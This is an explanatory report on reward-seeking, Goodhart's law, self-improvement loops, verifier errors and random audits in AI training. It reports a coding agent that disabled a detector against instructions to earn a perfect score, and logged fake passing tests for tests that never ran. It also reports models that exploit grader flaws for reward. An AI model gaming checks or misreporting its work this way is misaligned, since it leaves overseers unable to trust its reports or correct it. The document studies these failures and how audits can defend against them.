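One possible explanation is the variety of training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many of them, such as reward-seeking.

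An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. A model can solve a task with skills specific to that task or by working out what the grader wants. For illustration, suppose that practice on one task improves grader reasoning on every other task by a tenth as much, and improves task-specific skills elsewhere by only a hundredth as much. With 100 tasks, grader reasoning improves

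1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9

times as fast as with one task, while task-specific skills improve 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times as fast. In the toy model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough.

The conclusion assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and that it transfers to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. The toy model also assumes that improving at one way of doing a task does not improve the other, which its author thinks is probably unrealistic. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic also transfers well without being reward-seeking. Checking evidence carefully might be another such skill, so varied tasks with accurate graders could favour it too.

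### When an imperfect measure remains useful

Many imperfect measures remain useful under moderate optimisation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses measures that equal the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

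A simple example shows how the amount of optimisation matters. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed and a grader measures it perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the grader give full marks regardless of quality. The table shows what happens when the grader picks the best of n answers, choosing at random if several get full marks. Quality is in standard deviations above the average answer.

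| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner contains the phrase | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The grader is equally reliable in every row, but it helps a great deal when choosing among 100 answers and not at all when choosing among 10,000. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a grader is wrong and how large its errors are among the answers that optimisation will favour. Measuring accuracy on ordinary answers provides little information about the size of those errors.

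A grader's error also matters more if a model can learn to trigger it, as one did with the verifier that accepted answers containing "python". In the example above, the phrase appears by chance. If training or reasoning about the grader leads the model to use the phrase in half of its answers, the highest-scoring of only ten answers will contain it 99.9% of the time.

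## Self-improvement over many rounds, and what outside audits add

A self-improvement loop repeats this selection, and each round starts from what the last one kept, so one grading error can affect every later round. The best-documented example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that uses benchmark scores where the original Gödel machine required proofs.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

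Zhang and colleagues built the agent around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and only the code around it could change. The agent's first version had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new version is then tested on a coding benchmark. It joins the archive if it still runs and can edit code.

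Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent gained a tool for replacing single passages of a file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the modifications, or when the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

Part of such a gain can be luck in selection. In a second run, on the Polyglot programming exercises, the score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search (from 14.0% to 38.0%), but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark (from 14.2% to 30.7%). Other tests suggest that most of the improvement was real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which played no part in its selection. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original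 agent.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

The agent sometimes made false claims about its own work. When the agent's history grew long, Claude would write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, shows a log of passing results for tests that never ran. Such logs became part of the agent's context, so it later treated its code changes as tested.

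The researchers ran a separate experiment to see whether the agent could fix this. They ran it for 150 rounds and scored each version by its average on only three tasks, each worth up to 2 points. A version earned up to 1 point for avoiding false claims of tool use and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. To detect false claims, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool record.

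Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the starting agent. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and logged tool use in a different format. The detector still searched for the old markers, so it found no false claims, although the agent had not solved the problem. A developer choosing by score would have picked version 114 over version 96, which came second with 1.67 and partly fixed the problem by deleting claims of tool use from the output when no tool had run.

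Sakana AI says the researchers caught the hack because the archive preserves every code change, so they could read the edit behind the perfect score. They had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it did not prevent this hack because the agent could still change the log that the detector read. The paper documents one such version in one run, which is too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen.

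### The gap between judging and producing

Many loops change the model's parameters and use the model as its own grader. This can work only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the difference with the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers that pass the model's check − accuracy of all its answers

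Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and its check passes 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 32% of all answers are right and pass, and 18% are wrong and pass. So 32/50 = 64% of the passing answers are right, compared with 40% of all answers, and the gap is 24 points.

If the next model perfectly imitates the passing answers, it will be right 64% of the time. If the check's errors are random each time, a second round of filtering raises accuracy to 83%. But if the check always gives the same result for the same answer, everything the new model writes has already passed, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 64%.

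In experiments on school mathematics, Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, some of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point for every model tested, perhaps because a model that has not learned a fact can neither state it nor recognise it. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check by rule, but only the largest models benefited from checking their own solutions. One of them solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. Combining different types of check often widened the gap. Song and colleagues also varied the generator and checker separately, and found that a given checker helped less with a stronger generator,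 because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot. Errors therefore become harder to detect in a loop that improves its generator but not its checker.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Later work found a larger gap for some facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could reliably check these facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

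The gap was therefore largest for facts that a model had seen often enough to recognise but not to recall. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score half the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it rejected its own errors equally often, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87% (0.40/0.46). But the researchers supplied the false scores in the test, and a model may be more likely to accept its own errors. This could be one reason why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia.

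Facts that change are a particular risk. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on new answers, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A loop that relied on the model to check answers could therefore keep outdated claims in its training data. The researchers did not test self-improvement. In the commercial models they examined, more reasoning before answering did not close the gap between the answers the models gave and those they accepted.

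### Narrower answers

A loop can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while making rare correct answers even rarer. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 5%. After several rounds, these figures become 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 32.5% to 47.6%, but the chance of answering the second question correctly at least once in 100 attempts falls from 99.4% to 9.5%.

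Song and colleagues found that, over successive rounds, the chance of at least one correct answer rose when the model had a few attempts and fell when it had many. They suggest that the model could not recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them.

A perfect grader does not necessarily prevent this. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used a small programming language for transforming strings, where an interpreter could check every solution exactly. Training helped in each round, but with enough attempts the original model overtook the trained one in every run. As in the DeepSeekMath experiments, training mostly made existing abilities easier to use.

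Other researchers hope to sustain the loop by improving the grader too. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a teacher model writes problems, judges the data and guides a student. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's past parameters, so only changes that persist across many batches reach the teacher. This should filter out random errors, but a misconception that the student repeats consistently would still reach the teacher.

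Some correct answers rest on faulty reasoning, and training on them can also carry that reasoning into later rounds. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) therefore checks the reasoning before keeping a solution. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), there is still no agreed explanation of why self-improvement loops degrade.

### Training on unfiltered and filtered model text

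Training on unfiltered text from earlier models can be enough to degrade a model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem, called model collapse, widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare material is the most vulnerable. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each new model learns from 1,000 texts by the previous one. The chance that none of the first new model's training texts mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact disappears, it cannot return without outside data, and the chance that it is gone after ten rounds is about 84%.

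Filtering can prevent collapse, as *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued, but the result then depends on the filter. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) uses a simple statistical model to analyse filters that rely on mistaken assumptions, and finds that they can make the trained model either better or worse.

For example, suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and the filter favours answers near 11. Moving towards 11 improves a model whose estimates centre on 6 but worsens one that starts at 10.2. The filter can therefore help in early rounds and do harm later, once the model is more accurate than the filter.

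### Musk's plan for Grok

In June 2025 Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, announced that xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train Grok's successor on the result.

Having Grok correct the corpus used to train its successor could reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose a corpus contains a million claims, of which 5% are false. Grok corrects 80% of the false claims but also replaces 2% of the true ones with false ones. That leaves 10,000 old errors and adds 19,000 new ones, so the share of false claims falls from 5% to 2.9%. But about two thirds of the remaining errors are now claims that Grok introduced and judged to be true. A successor trained on the new corpus would probably agree with them, and the corpus would no longer contain the original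 statements that contradict them. An outside reviewer with the original corpus could check a random sample of the edits.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Its announcement emphasised reinforcement learning on a wider range of checkable tasks and did not mention a rewritten corpus. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and fact-checks, with many articles adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia applies a similar idea to a public reference work, but it is not evidence that xAI carried out the retraining plan.

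### When reward rises and correctness falls

In the cases so far, people could compare a model's output with something outside the loop. Moya and colleagues ask what happens when training has only a fixed, imperfect verifier. As before, p is the acceptance rate, q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and correctness is C = p(1 − q). During training, C changes at the rate

dC/dt = (1 − q) × dp/dt − p × dq/dt

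The first term is the gain from more accepted answers, and the second is the loss as accepted answers shift towards errors. Correctness therefore falls whenever

p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt

Moya and colleagues prove that this inequality holds at some point in a training run if and only if a later model in that run has higher reward but lower correctness than an earlier one.

Suppose a model's answers are 30% correct and 5% accepted errors. After training, 25% are correct and 45% are accepted errors.

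| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30% | 25% |
| Accepted errors | 5% | 45% |
| Average reward (p) | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong (q) | 14% | 64% |

The reward doubles while correctness falls by a sixth. If we average the starting and final values, the rise in acceptance adds 0.607 × 0.35 = 21.25 percentage points to correctness, and the shift towards errors subtracts 0.525 × 0.5 = 26.25 points, for a net loss of 5 points.

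Whether errors take over depends on how updates spread between answers. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. The share of errors among accepted answers grows when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so errors can reinforce themselves as they become more common.

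In the simplest case, with one answer of each type and a separate parameter for each, the more common of the two accepted answers becomes even more common relative to the other. In the table, correct answers start out six times as common as accepted errors, so errors could not overtake them in that case. Errors could overtake correct answers in a model that shares parameters between answers, for instance if one shortcut works on many questions.

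Moya and colleagues also ran small simulations in which the verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

The theory assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, that the verifier and the mix of questions stay fixed, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps. Real training estimates the gradient from samples and takes larger steps. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, the formula for C needs another term to account for them.

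### Why the training record cannot settle the question

The median example shows why the training record alone is not enough to detect accepted errors. Suppose general programs, which work for every list, fall from 30% to 25% of answers, while odd-only programs, which fail on lists of even length, rise from 5% to 45%. The training record fits each row below.

| Which accepted programs are correct | Correct before | Correct after |
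|---|---|---|
| Both types | 35% | 70% |
| General programs only | 30% | 25% |
| Odd-only programs only | 5% | 45% |

The first row would be right if users only needed medians of odd-length lists. The third is absurd to anyone who knows what a median is, but the verdicts don't rule it out. The verdicts, and therefore the updates, are the same in all three cases.

Knowing that some errors exist is not enough to find them. Suppose a monitor uses only the record and labels a particular general program correct. That label is right in the second row and wrong in the third. Moya and colleagues show that for any accepted answer, every such monitor has at least a 50% chance of error under some assignment of correct labels that fits the record.

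Attempts to control training face the same limit. To reduce errors without losing correct answers, a developer would have to make odd-only programs rarer in the second case and general programs rarer in the third, and no rule based on the record can do both. A penalty for moving away from the starting model may limit how much errors grow, but it cannot guarantee that the model keeps its correct answers.

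### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues get the missing information by auditing some of the accepted answers to see whether they are correct. Their method uses a batch of answers to estimate a direction ĝ that raises the acceptance rate and a direction ĥ that makes accepted errors more likely. If each accepted answer has a one in four chance of being audited, each error found counts four times to account for errors in the unaudited answers.

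Simply moving against ĥ could also suppress correct answers, because the two types share parameters. The method therefore first removes the part of ĥ that lies along ĝ:

v = ĥ − (ĝ·ĥ/|ĝ|²)ĝ

It then subtracts a multiple of v from the ordinary update. To a first approximation, this correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so correct answers must replace any accepted errors it removes.

In theory, this limits the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

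q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here t is training time, λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on errors, and D is an upper limit on the verifier's push towards errors. The effect of the starting errors fades, but if the push continues, a remainder of up to D/(4λκ) can persist. The guarantee holds only if audits cover all the accepted errors the model produces and the correction stays effective throughout training.

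The researchers tested the method on a model with half a billion parameters. The model had to turn six digits into twelve by applying given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every question included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Training lasted 20 rounds and used 320 answers. The table shows results on new questions, averaged over five runs.

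| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without removing the overlap, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293, and correctness fell by only two points. The simpler correction, which subtracts ĥ itself, ended up at least as accurate (last row). Removing the overlap mainly sped up progress. After five rounds, accuracy on a separate set of questions was 85.0% with this step and 65.6% without it.

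The result is strong evidence that a few correct labels can reverse reward hacking when one easily identified shortcut causes most of the errors. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, which make many kinds of error. The audit labels were also all correct, because a program supplied them.

### How many answers to audit

Audits can also show how far to trust a grader, even if developers do not use them to correct training. Suppose an auditor checks n answers at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this happening is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

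r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 checks, the limit is 0.99%. If 1% of answers were wrong, all 300 would pass only about 4.9% of the time.

| Random checks with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the auditor finds one error in 300 checks, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three errors it rises to about 2.6%. The required number of checks hardly depends on how many answers the system produces. But a limit of 1% allows 10,000 errors in a million answers. There is a 97% chance that 300 checks will miss an error that affects one answer in 10,000, and optimisation could later make that error common.

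Developers can look for rare errors by auditing suspicious or very high-scoring answers more often. To estimate the overall error rate, they then have to weight each audited answer by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Every answer needs some chance of selection, because the estimate would leave out errors in answers that auditors could never pick.

### Random, independent and repeated audits

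The calculation fails if the sample is not random, as with user complaints, which come mostly from people who noticed an error. If a system can predict which answers auditors will check, it can be accurate on those and less accurate on the rest. Developers should therefore choose the sample after the system has produced its answers, using random numbers that it cannot see or influence.

Auditors also need evidence that the system cannot alter. The log in the tool-use experiment did not meet this requirement, because the agent's own code wrote the markers. It would be safer for the software that runs the tools to write the log and store it where the agent cannot edit it. The auditors' labels and list of selected answers need the same protection.

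If developers use audit results to correct training, those audits become part of the training signal. The model may improve only on the kinds of error the auditors found. To measure the result, developers need a separate sample that never affects training.

A clean audit applies only to the version it tested. In the example where the reward doubled, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 14% to 64% during training, so an early audit would have been badly out of date. If an auditor checks 300 answers from each new version, each 95% limit can still fail by chance up to 5% of the time. Over 20 independent rounds, the chance of at least one failure could reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep each limit at 1% and be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the auditor would need about 600 error-free checks per round.

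### When auditors are unsure

These limits also assume that auditors recognise errors. If they miss a random fifth of them, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 checks with no errors found rises from 0.99% to about 1.2% (0.99%/0.8). But if all the auditors share a misconception, they will miss the resulting errors however many answers they check. Using their labels to correct training could then make true answers rarer. The unbiased estimate of ĥ also depends on correct labels, so the results of Moya and colleagues do not cover systematic mistakes by auditors.

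Auditors may be unable to give a verdict on disputed questions. Suppose they check 300 answers, find no errors in 270 and cannot decide about the other 30. Leaving out the undecided answers gives an upper limit of about 1.1% on the error rate for claims that auditors can settle. The error rate for all the answers could be close to zero or above 10%, depending on how many of the undecided answers are wrong. More checks of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the share that auditors cannot decide, but would not show how many of those answers are true.
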